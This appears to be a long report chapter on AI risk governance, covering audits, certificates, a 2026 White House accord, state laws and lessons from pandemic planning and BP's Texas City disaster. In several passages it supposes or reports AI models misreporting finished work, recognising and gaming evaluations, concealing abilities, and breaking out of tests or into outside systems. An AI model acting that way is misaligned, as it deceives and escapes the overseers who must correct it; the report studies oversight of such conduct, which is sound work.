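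The EU code has adopted much of this structure. Signatories assign systemic risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and independent assurance to different people, and give them appropriate resources. So a company can combine separate and integrated processes. It can keep separate thresholds and a separate stopping rule for catastrophic risks, so that it considers them regardless of their scores, and still use the same budget process, board committee and internal auditors as for its other risks.

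This arrangement suits developers but not the fictional insurer, which has no model to test and no training run to pause. A framework of its own would have nothing to cover. The insurer would do better to ask whether its supplier has a framework and what would make the supplier stop work on a model.

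## What an AI audit or certificate examines

If the fictional insurer asks its supplier what would make it stop work on a model, the supplier may reply with a certificate or an auditor's report. Either document could come from several very different kinds of examination, all of which companies call audits. Suppose the supplier's model has learned in training to claim it has finished work it has not done. The table shows what each kind of audit could reveal about this fault.

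| Type of audit | Main evidence | What it could show about the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certification of a management system | Policies, risk registers, interviews, samples of records | Whether the supplier has a procedure for finding such faults |
| Attestation of internal controls | Records of the controls in use, often over several months | Whether the limits and logs around the model worked |
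| Technical evaluation | The model's behaviour in tests, sometimes its internal workings | The fault itself, if the tests bring it out |
| Safety investigation | Emails, incident records, interviews with staff | Whether employees had noticed the fault, and what managers did about it |

In an attestation, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's own statement about its controls. The best-known American version is SOC 2, which always covers security and can also cover matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls as of one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For the bank that capped its invoice agent at $20,000 per payment, a Type 2 report could be good evidence that the cap held, but it would not cover the agent's goals.

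A technical evaluation examines the model directly, but passing it may mean little if the model can recognise a test. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault. A sound model passes the evaluation 99% of the time, and a faulty one passes 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test. After a pass, the chance of a fault is still about 9.2%. If a faulty model passed only 10% of the time, a pass would cut the chance to about 1.1%, but the evaluator's report might look the same in both cases.

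A safety investigation can find things that happened before anyone wrote a policy or ran a test. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing of models, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A certifier who sampled the company's policies could easily have missed those emails. But investigations usually start after an accident, which would be too late for a permanent loss of control, so they would have to start from near misses instead.

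### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit step by step

If the insurer wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its claims agent, it first writes a scope statement, such as "operation and monitoring of the claims agent at head office". The auditor will check how the insurer chooses and supervises its supplier, but will not visit the supplier or examine how it trained the model.

The first stage is mainly a review of documents. The auditor reads the insurer's risk method, risk register, impact assessments and statement of applicability, which lists the controls the insurer has chosen and why. In row 6 of the register, "advanced AI acts against human intent", the auditor finds an owner, a control, a score within the risk appetite and a scenario about mistaken payments. The auditor may ask why the row covers nothing larger. If the insurer replies that it considered a loss of human control too remote, and its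 records show that it followed its own method, it has met the standard.

In the second stage, the auditor interviews staff, usually on site, and samples records to see whether the insurer does what its documents describe. An employee who has to approve 400 batches of payments a day has 100,000 to approve in a year of 250 working days. If staff had skipped the approval for 1% of those batches, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have a 78% chance of finding no skipped approvals. A sample with no skipped approvals would show that someone had approved each of the 25 batches, but not whether 72 seconds was long enough to judge each one.

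The auditor records each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended, such as when the insurer has never done a risk assessment. A minor one is more limited, such as a single row without an owner. The auditor would therefore record a missing owner, but not a missing scenario about loss of human control, unless the insurer's own method required that scenario.

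After the audit, the certifier decides whether to issue the certificate. A-LIGN's *Impartiality, Inquiries, and Audit Methodology* describes how one American certifier makes this decision for ISO standards in general. A decision-maker reviews the audit file and the company's plans for correcting any nonconformities, and withholds the certificate while problems remain open. A company that takes too long to correct them must start again with a new initial audit.

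The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and the company needs a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. A-LIGN can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the company misses these audits or leaves nonconformities open. It also refuses to narrow a certificate's scope if the company is trying to avoid nonconformities. This sensible rule does not stop a company from choosing a narrow scope initially.

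If the supplier updates its model every month, the insurer could install a dozen new versions in the year between audits. The auditor can check whether the insurer repeated its own tests after each update, which is useful, but the certificate will not show whether the latest version has a new fault.

### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for all certifiers of management systems, requires them to be impartial and to have someone outside the audit team make the final certification decision. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. The main ones cover how much time a certifier must allow for an audit and the competence of auditors, who need to understand AI as well as management systems. A separate accreditation body checks that the certifier meets both standards.

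Certifiers also may not sell consulting on the management systems they certify, because they would be judging their own advice. A-LIGN's policy excludes such consulting, and A-LIGN reviews its client relationships for other conflicts of interest. One conflict remains because the company under audit chooses and pays the certifier.

ISO/IEC 42006 should make it harder for someone who knows nothing about AI to certify an AI company. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, so even an auditor who understood exactly how a model might deceive its developers could not refuse a certificate on the grounds that the risk of catastrophe was too high.

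### What the certificates of AI companies cover

A certificate can cover a whole company or just a few products. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for four services: Textract, which turns scanned documents into text; Transcribe, which turns speech into text; Q Business, a workplace assistant; and Bedrock, which lets customers use models from several developers. In 2025, Microsoft obtained one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, assistants that run largely on models other companies trained.

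Both companies also train large models of their own. A list of certified products does not show whether the certificate covers that training, and a customer could easily assume it does.

Anthropic's certificate, from January 2025, appears to be broader. The company said it covers its AI management system, including policies for designing, developing and deploying AI, and testing to check that systems behave as intended. This suggests that the scope includes training, and the testing is closely related to misalignment. However, only the certificate's scope statement can confirm what the auditor examined, and no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found the risk of catastrophe acceptable.

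An ordinary software firm's certificate is easier to interpret. For example, a firm with 80 employees might sell a scheduling tool built on a purchased model, and its certificate's scope might be "development and support of the scheduling product". Training is outside the scope because the firm does not train models, and the firm may reasonably leave human extinction out of its risk register. But the firm and a frontier developer could put the same badge on their websites.

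### Why companies pay for certificates

Companies usually get AI certificates because their customers ask for them. If 200 customers each send a software firm a questionnaire that takes a day to answer, the firm spends most of one employee's year on replies. A certificate can replace many of those answers. Microsoft requires some suppliers of AI systems to have ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so those suppliers need it to keep their contracts. Customers mostly want to know whether a product will leak their data or treat people unfairly, and a certifier can satisfy them without considering catastrophic risk.

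The law can provide another reason. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. It offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and also complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Consultants used the defence as a selling point for both the NIST framework and the ISO standard. But Colorado postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results. It dropped both the required risk programmes and the defence.

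Texas still has a similar defence, in force since January 2026. A company that discovers a violation through its own review can use the defence if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The Profile's twelve risks don't include misalignment, so a company can qualify without having studied it. That is reasonable for a law about discrimination and other specific abuses, but the defence gives companies no reason to look harder at loss of control.

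### The White House accord

The most prominent promise of outside audits so far deals with alignment by name. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

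1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
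4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The structure resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett proposed for AI developers in 2022, with an outside auditor added. It is better suited to catastrophic risk than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because it covers training and the auditor's findings go to directors.

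However, none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. For example, a monitoring system could work as intended and show that a model was badly misaligned. The auditor could truthfully report that the system was working, and the company would have to fix the problem but could continue training in the meantime.

The accord also has no legal force, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. According to Mascellino, the document includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

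The original text contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement, in which SpaceX appears as the owner of xAI.

| Step for each company | Due |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
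| Sign a contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for building the technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
| Have independent directors review whether it is keeping to the accord (a target only) | End of January 2027 |

Each company has to hire an auditor up to a month before its minimum standards have to exist, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditor will measure the controls against. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee that meets in January may therefore have no outside findings to discuss.

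The December statement describes the controls in somewhat narrower terms than the accord. It says they should monitor alignment "around critical areas" and ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. After a year in which models broke out of several tests, unauthorised access is an obvious place to start, and an auditor can check for it. A model that used its authorised access to pursue a harmful goal would be harder to catch.

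### What the auditors object to

Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord came from people who sell audits. Avani Desai, who runs the American assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that two developers could both keep the promise through assessments of very different rigour.

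For example, two developers that both hire an external auditor by 31 December could get very different audits. One could pay a consultant to spend two weeks reading policies the consultant had helped to write, while the other could give a team of specialists six months with its models, staff and incident records.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent checks on the quality of the work. She also wants reports to state what the assessor left out, because customers may take a favourable report on a narrow question as approval of the whole system. The assessor must also be free to report bad news, even if the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope.

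Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN made a related case for rules "for people like me" in the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to its summary, a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. If a thorough audit costs $5 million, a superficial one costs $200,000 and both satisfy the accord, a developer that wants only the signature will buy the cheaper one.

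Both firms would profit from stricter rules. They already hold accreditations that a new competitor would need time and money to obtain, and Schellman issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Fortune disclosed above Desai's article that Schellman sells the services she discusses. Her remedies therefore warrant caution, but the gap she describes is real, since the accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator" without defining either term.

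Accreditation is the remedy that most needs care. If the companies could hire only accredited assurance firms, they might have to exclude small research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which know much more about deception in models than most accountants. Desai accepts that a full assessment needs both kinds of expertise. She suggests accreditation only "where appropriate", which leaves room for mixed teams.

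Accountants have started to add technical tests to their own products. Desai mentions that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and a company called AIUC offer a SOC 2 examination combined with tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. This is a clear improvement on yearly surveillance, but the tests apply to agents that companies sell or use, so they would not reach a model still in training.

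### Illinois and the proposals for deeper audits

Illinois has gone further than the White House by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require such audits.

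How much these audits reveal will depend on the standard the auditors use. Checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework would show if it had skipped a test it promised to run, but not if the framework's thresholds were too high, because the developer would have written the standard itself.

A congressional discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), puts independent verification of frontier developers in the same part of the bill as transparency and whistleblower protection. Whistleblower protection belongs with verification because an employee who can safely talk to an auditor can point to emails that a sample would miss. The draft has not become law, and Duball reported in September that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

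Some researchers argue that auditors should examine a developer's whole organisation as well as its models. That would include the systems it uses internally, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. They propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell what an audit could conclude. The lowest level would be the baseline for frontier AI in general, and the second would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, verification would be continuous and would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

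A scale like this would address one of Desai's complaints, because a two-week review of documents could no longer pass for a six-month investigation. Its supporters accept that it also requires many more qualified auditors, oversight of those auditors and clear rules on liability. Deeper access also increases the risk that a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) will leak, because more outsiders can reach them.

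Governments could do the most sensitive audit work themselves. After comparing audit regimes in nine other fields, researchers recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that look inside a model. Private firms could audit governance and security, since such audits are well established elsewhere. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly proposes combining developers' own tests, outside assessment and government testing. The government tests would be compulsory before release for the most advanced models. They would apply to Microsoft if its models reached that level, but they would also burden its competitors.

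More access does not help if nobody knows how to interpret the results. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor could therefore run every agreed test correctly and still miss an ability the tests were not designed to measure.

### Can accounting methods handle a risk with no history?

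Supporters of AI audits often point to accounting. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judges in *Financial Assurance* that American rules have been relatively effective in providing assurance about companies' accounts. Private bodies lead the writing of standards, and regulators oversee them. The ideas NTIA collected for AI include an oversight board for auditors, modelled on the one Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal.

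An AI auditor needs independence, access to evidence and someone to check the quality of the work, just as a financial auditor does. Auditors can also use sampling to test controls that people use thousands of times a year, such as payment approvals.

Sampling works much less well for rare failures. If a model completes 3,000 independent tests without a dangerous action, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous actions is below about one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem auditors don't have when they sample invoices.

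A better argument for the accounting approach is that auditors already examine estimates of future events. An energy company, for example, has to estimate what it will cost to dismantle a nuclear plant decades from now. The auditor checks the data, the method and the assumptions, and may produce a separate estimate for comparison. An auditor could examine a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk in the same way. The auditor would not need to know the true probability to find important problems, such as a likelihood score of 1 that came from a ten-minute conversation, or the exclusion of the one expert who disagreed.

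An auditor can compare the estimated cost of dismantling a nuclear plant with actual costs, because people have dismantled nuclear plants before. There are no past cases of a permanent loss of human control against which to check a company's estimate of its probability. An auditor can show that the estimate lacks support, but cannot confirm that 0.01% is right and 1% is wrong.

When financial auditors cannot get enough evidence about a company's accounts, they can issue a disclaimer of opinion, declining to say whether the accounts are sound. Investors and lenders treat this as a serious warning. An AI auditor could do the same for catastrophic risk, and at present that may often be the honest result. A disclaimer would affect a training run only if the developer or a regulator had decided beforehand that training could not continue without a favourable opinion, and the White House accord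 contains no such condition.

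## Whether listing a catastrophic risk brings it attention

An auditor can confirm that a company has put catastrophic AI risk in its register and named an owner. The entry makes a difference only if people then do something they would not otherwise have done, such as hiring a specialist, running another test or postponing a launch. People who want companies to list the risk expect this to happen in three steps:

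1. A risk in the register gets an owner.
2. The owner gets money, staff and a hearing from the board.
3. The money, the staff and the board's interest make the risk smaller.

Sceptics expect something else:

1. Managers and directors have limited attention.
2. A register draws that attention to frequent problems that are easy to measure.
3. People therefore note a rare catastrophe once and then neglect it.

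Suppose the fictional insurer's risk committee meets four times a year for three hours. The privacy officer brings it nine incidents and a letter from a regulator, while the owner of row 6, "advanced AI acts against human intent", has nothing new to report. If the committee spends 90% of its time on risks with incidents to discuss, it has 72 minutes a year for the rest. Divided equally among twelve risks without incidents, that leaves six minutes a year for row 6.

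Six minutes is still more than the committee would give a risk that is not on the register. To show that listing a risk does harm, sceptics need evidence of something worse than neglect, such as false reassurance.

### How 684 government documents treat the risks they mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed count of this kind. It covers 684 US federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposed bills and executive orders. Because these are government documents, they provide only indirect evidence of what happens after a company lists a risk in its register.

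The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A document got a 1 if it did not mention the risk, a 2 if it mentioned the risk in a few sentences without specific measures, and a 3 if it had "good coverage", with clear procedures for dealing with the risk, usually in at least a paragraph. The researchers chose this model after comparing several with human reviewers on six documents.

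None of the 24 risks got good coverage in more than half of the documents that mentioned it. Over half of the risks got good coverage in fewer than a third of the documents that mentioned them.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
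| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Interactions among many AI agents | 9 | 1 | 11% |

About three-quarters of the documents that mention misalignment go no further, which is evidence against the view that a mention leads to action. But these figures give the sceptics little support either, because officials who mentioned misalignment covered it well about as often as officials who mentioned privacy. The difference is that almost five times as many documents mention privacy. If companies behave the same way, the main obstacle is getting misalignment into the document, which is an argument for listing it.

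Hung and colleagues suggest that risks with an established place in regulation, such as privacy and security, are more likely to get practical detail. Their own shares of 26% and 22% do not support this, but their collection excludes general privacy and security laws that never mention AI, and those laws may contain the detail.

The figure for misalignment is sensitive to a few documents. It would have been 39% with five more well-covered documents and 13% with five fewer. The few officials who wrote about misalignment may also have cared about it already, in which case mentioning it did not cause them to cover it in detail. And a document can describe a procedure that nobody follows. Hung and colleagues raise the possibility of "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk without turning it into enforceable terms, but they accept that they cannot establish this from length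 and detail alone.

### What is known about companies

Outsiders cannot repeat the count on companies' private risk registers. Annual reports are the nearest public substitute. Those that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read were often as vague about harm to society as the federal documents. But a company that tells investors little about such harm could still be doing a great deal about it internally.

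Surveys of risk managers suggest that they worry more about a risk after it has happened. The insurance broker Aon regularly asks risk managers and executives around the world to rank the threats to their companies. Respondents ranked pandemics 60th in its 2019 *Global Risk Management Survey* and seventh in the 2021 edition, after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

A ranking of worries does not measure spending, though. A better test would take companies that list loss of control and similar companies that do not, and compare the staff and money they assign to that risk and the launches they delay because of it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The most detailed evidence on what happens to a rare risk after an organisation lists it comes from older fields, where official inquiries have had access to internal records.

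### Britain's top national risk

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the British government's risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency the country faced. The health department owned the risk, and ministers gave it their attention. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, he was briefed on his first day that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of happening in any year and would kill 750,000 people in a "reasonable worst case". Multiplying those figures gives 22,500 deaths a year, about twelve times the number on British roads.

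The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) nevertheless found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and could not have coped well with any catastrophic emergency.

In 2016 the government rehearsed for the listed risk, a flu pandemic, in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 lessons. Ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on them, but its work fell two years behind. Officials then moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the Cabinet-level body that had started the programme effectively ceased to exist. Scotland's equivalent board met every two months until November 2018 and then not at all until June 2019. In June 2020, during the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

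The UK government's emergency planning offers strong evidence that attention is limited. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that when there are many emergencies, "of necessity some of the work is set aside". Since 2009, at least 32 events had forced the Cabinet Office to shift staff and priorities. A risk that had not yet happened got less attention than ones with deadlines, even though it was at the top of the list.

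Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, defended the decision, saying that Operation Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Other witnesses credited the operation with larger stocks of critical medicines and better knowledge of supply chains. But the flu programme was already going to miss its 2018 deadline, so the plans for leaving the European Union do not fully explain the neglect.

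### The wrong scenario and false reassurance

Money and staff could not have helped much where the scenario was wrong. For infectious disease, the government's 2019 assessment included only a flu pandemic that killed 820,000 people and an outbreak of some other new disease that killed 200. Covid-19 fit neither scenario, because it was not influenza but had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023. Planners had also treated most flu deaths as unavoidable, so they focused on managing the deaths and gave little thought to stopping the disease from spreading.

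The fictional insurer made the same kind of error with its scenario about mistaken payments. Even with an unlimited budget, the owner of row 6 could have spent it all on payment approvals.

Some entries also reassured people without good reason. Between 2008 and 2019, national assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a plan for another outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that had spread to several countries in 2003. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received one, and was not satisfied that the plan had ever existed.

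The Welsh government kept a corporate risk register much like a company's. The 2014 version named pandemic influenza, but the 2019 version covered every kind of emergency with the phrase "disruption event". Meanwhile, the scores implied that Wales had become better able to limit the effects of a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, the government's most senior official, later admitted that the entries were too general and "probably gave some inappropriate assurance". The register itself did harm, because a better score gave officials less reason to check whether Wales was ready.

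Northern Ireland's health department warned in its 2018/2019 risk register that health and social care services might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning, but too little action followed. Officials told the Inquiry that the department lacked the resources.

Listing the risk may still have helped Britain, which by 2020 had stockpiles of protective equipment and a draft emergency law that it might otherwise have lacked. The owner of catastrophic risk at a frontier developer could in principle achieve more than ministers could, because a developer can stop training a model, whereas ministers could not have stopped a pandemic.

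### Good injury figures at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Refinery engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which are fairly common and usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare and can kill many people at once.

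BP asked an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine how it managed safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to measure process safety. BP took the improvement in those rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of a major accident, which the panel called a "false sense of confidence".

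Low injury rates are weak evidence of a low explosion risk. If neglected maintenance raises a refinery's annual chance of an explosion from 2% to 10%, the refinery still has a 90% chance of getting through the next year without one. In that same year, managers could halve the number of falls and demonstrate the improvement with injury figures.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a July 2004 visit to the refinery by the head of BP's refining business. Managers there reported a "best ever" injury rate, but they had no plan for the site's worsening process safety, even though a ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire four months earlier.

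The government's workplace safety inspectors also paid too little attention to catastrophic risks. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, they concentrated on sites with high injury rates and had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. Don Holmstrom, who supervised the Safety Board's investigation, said that this focus had "resulted in reduced attention" to rarer, catastrophic accidents. His statement is unusually direct support for the sceptics' claim that easily measured problems draw attention away from rare ones.

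But BP's employees and auditors had also seen the danger repeatedly. In 2003 an internal audit described the refinery's infrastructure and assets as in poor condition and warned that budgets were too small for the risks already identified. The site leader was disappointed because "many things have shown up before". In a maintenance review that year, the part of the refinery that later exploded fell below the minimum standard on 22 of 24 measures. In 2004 the refinery nevertheless added a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%.

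Managers even listed the danger in a planning document for 2005. Coburn's *What Went Wrong Update* quotes its key risks, which included the possibility that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". BP distributed the document eight days before the explosion, too late for the entry to have had much effect, but the audit findings had been available for more than a year.

A lack of awareness does not explain Texas City on its own. People found and recorded the problems, but those who knew about them did not control enough money to fix them. In 1999, when BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, the head of another refinery judged the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full. A risk owner with that much authority can make a difference, but few risk registers give an owner the right to refuse an order from head office.

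BP's directors received yearly reports from 1999 to 2005 that covered process safety, but staff combined the figures as they passed them upwards. By the time the reports reached the head of the refining and marketing business, they no longer included data on individual refineries. A director could have read them in full without learning that the Texas City refinery was in trouble. A frontier developer could repeat this mistake by averaging safety results across its models, because good results from nine models would hide bad results from a dangerous one.

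The Baker panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion, which was the Safety Board's job. It could not tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. It found large differences among refineries with the same corporate management system. Cherry Point had an environment where workers trusted their managers and spoke openly, but Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not.

Texas City and the pandemic are also a biased sample, because governments and companies commission inquiries after disasters, not after listing a risk has led someone to replace a pipe in time. Although the two cases show that listing a risk is not enough, they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

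### When directors have to pay attention

Directors of some companies have a personal legal reason to ask about rare disasters. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, require directors to make an honest attempt to oversee the company. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for breaching it, though they seldom succeed.

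One lawsuit that survived concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers received ten reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in the year before the outbreak, but there was no mention of them in that year's board minutes. The complaint also alleged that no board committee was responsible for food safety, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

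In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the Blue Bell case to proceed. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* quotes the ruling's central requirement, that directors "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable board-level system for monitoring and reporting. Blue Bell had followed some federal food safety rules, but the court saw that compliance as evidence about the company's managers, not its directors.

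The court also rejected the idea that managers could decide whether to tell the board about food safety. JD Supra explains that Blue Bell's managers gave the board general reports on operations and chose what to put in them, which was not enough for an "essential and mission critical" matter. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sends its board only the ten highest-scoring risks, because the directors would have no system for hearing about a central safety risk that never makes the top ten.

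Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board's audit committee oversaw risk in general, but the complaint said it concentrated on financial matters and did not regularly discuss aircraft safety. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let the main claims go ahead, including one that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

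### What the duty could mean for AI developers

Foley & Lardner stress that Blue Bell made a single product, so food safety was its central compliance issue. A company whose main product is a frontier model is in much the same position. If the courts applied Marchand to such a developer, its directors would probably need a committee responsible for catastrophic risk, regular discussions of it, and a rule requiring managers to report serious test results and near misses. An entry in the risk register would help only if it led to those reports.

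The board's duty of oversight applies most clearly when a company has broken the law. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework. A board with no way to find out whether its company was following the framework would look a lot like Blue Bell's. Before such laws existed, a director could more easily have described loss of control as a business risk the company was free to take.

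Soon after the *Marchand* ruling, *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* (Haas, Sotto et al., 2020) argued that it had implications for how boards oversee privacy and cybersecurity. Shareholders then sued the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company, but found that the directors had not broken any law or acted in bad faith, even though their oversight had been weak.

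Bad faith is hard to prove. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that directors are not liable just because their reporting system failed. Shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored clear warnings. A developer's board could therefore hold a short, poorly informed discussion of loss of control every quarter and be fairly safe from a lawsuit. The duty gives directors a reason to set up a system, but it does not specify how much risk to accept or when to stop training a model.

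A written entry still has some legal force. If directors receive a report that a model hides its mistakes from testers and do nothing, they risk a claim that they ignored a warning. Arranging never to receive such reports also exposes them to a claim, like the one against Blue Bell's directors. They are safest if they ask for the reports and act on them.

The duty also does little for people outside the company, because any money that directors or their insurers pay goes to the company rather than the victims. Its reach is uneven too. SpaceX, for example, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The fictional insurer's directors would face little risk of liability even in Delaware, since loss of control over frontier models is not central to the insurance business.

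### Conditions for a useful entry

Assigning an owner to a risk helps if that person can change its causes. Britain's health department could not close borders or run the economy, and Hallett recommended abolishing the system in which one department leads on emergencies that affect the whole country. The insurer's chief information security officer has even less influence over how a supplier trains its model. At a frontier developer, the owner would need the authority to delay a training run and should not be someone whose bonus depends on finishing it.

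Assigning a risk to an owner does not guarantee that the owner gets resources. Britain's officials lost their staff to the next emergency, and the auditors at Texas City repeatedly found the same faults while the budget shrank. A company can make such shortfalls less likely by setting aside money and computing power that managers may not move without the board's consent. It can also set deadlines that outsiders can see. Hallett proposed a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. The UK government says it has since designed a national programme of exercises and set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience.

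Resources reduce the risk only if people use them on the right problem. The Inquiry recommended planning for a range of scenarios instead of a single worst case, and having outside "red teams" challenge the government's assumptions. An AI developer following the first recommendation would plan for a model that conceals its abilities as well as for one that helps a criminal build a weapon.

The sceptics are right that attention is limited, but their claim that frequent, measurable problems absorb it holds only in some cases. It fits BP, which used one set of figures for two very different dangers, but not Britain, where officials neglected the rare risk even though it came first on the list. The Baker panel recommended giving process safety its own measures, including some that reveal trouble before an accident, and having an independent monitor report to the board for at least five years.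 An AI developer could similarly count how often its models evade a control or its monitoring fails, and report those figures separately from customer complaints.

Organizations neglect listed risks often enough that a board should check for it. Once a year, the directors could ask the risk's owner what the company spent on it, which decisions changed because of the entry, and which promised measures are late. They could also reject a lower score unless a test supports it, which would have caught the mistake in Wales.

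## Whether compliance makes organisations safer

Directors who ask what a register entry has changed are checking for what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation formally adopts a policy but carries on working as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why this happens even in honest organisations. Regulators, funders and the public give money and trust to organisations that have the departments, policies and procedures they expect of a modern organisation. But general rules often fit badly with particular jobs. Managers can keep the trust without disrupting the work by leaving the official structure in place, letting staff do the job as they see fit, and avoiding inspections that would expose the difference.

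One sign of decoupling is that an organisation counts activities instead of results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that treat patients but try to ignore information on how many they cure. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept credentials at face value, because a real inspection would suggest that they distrust the people they oversee. None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

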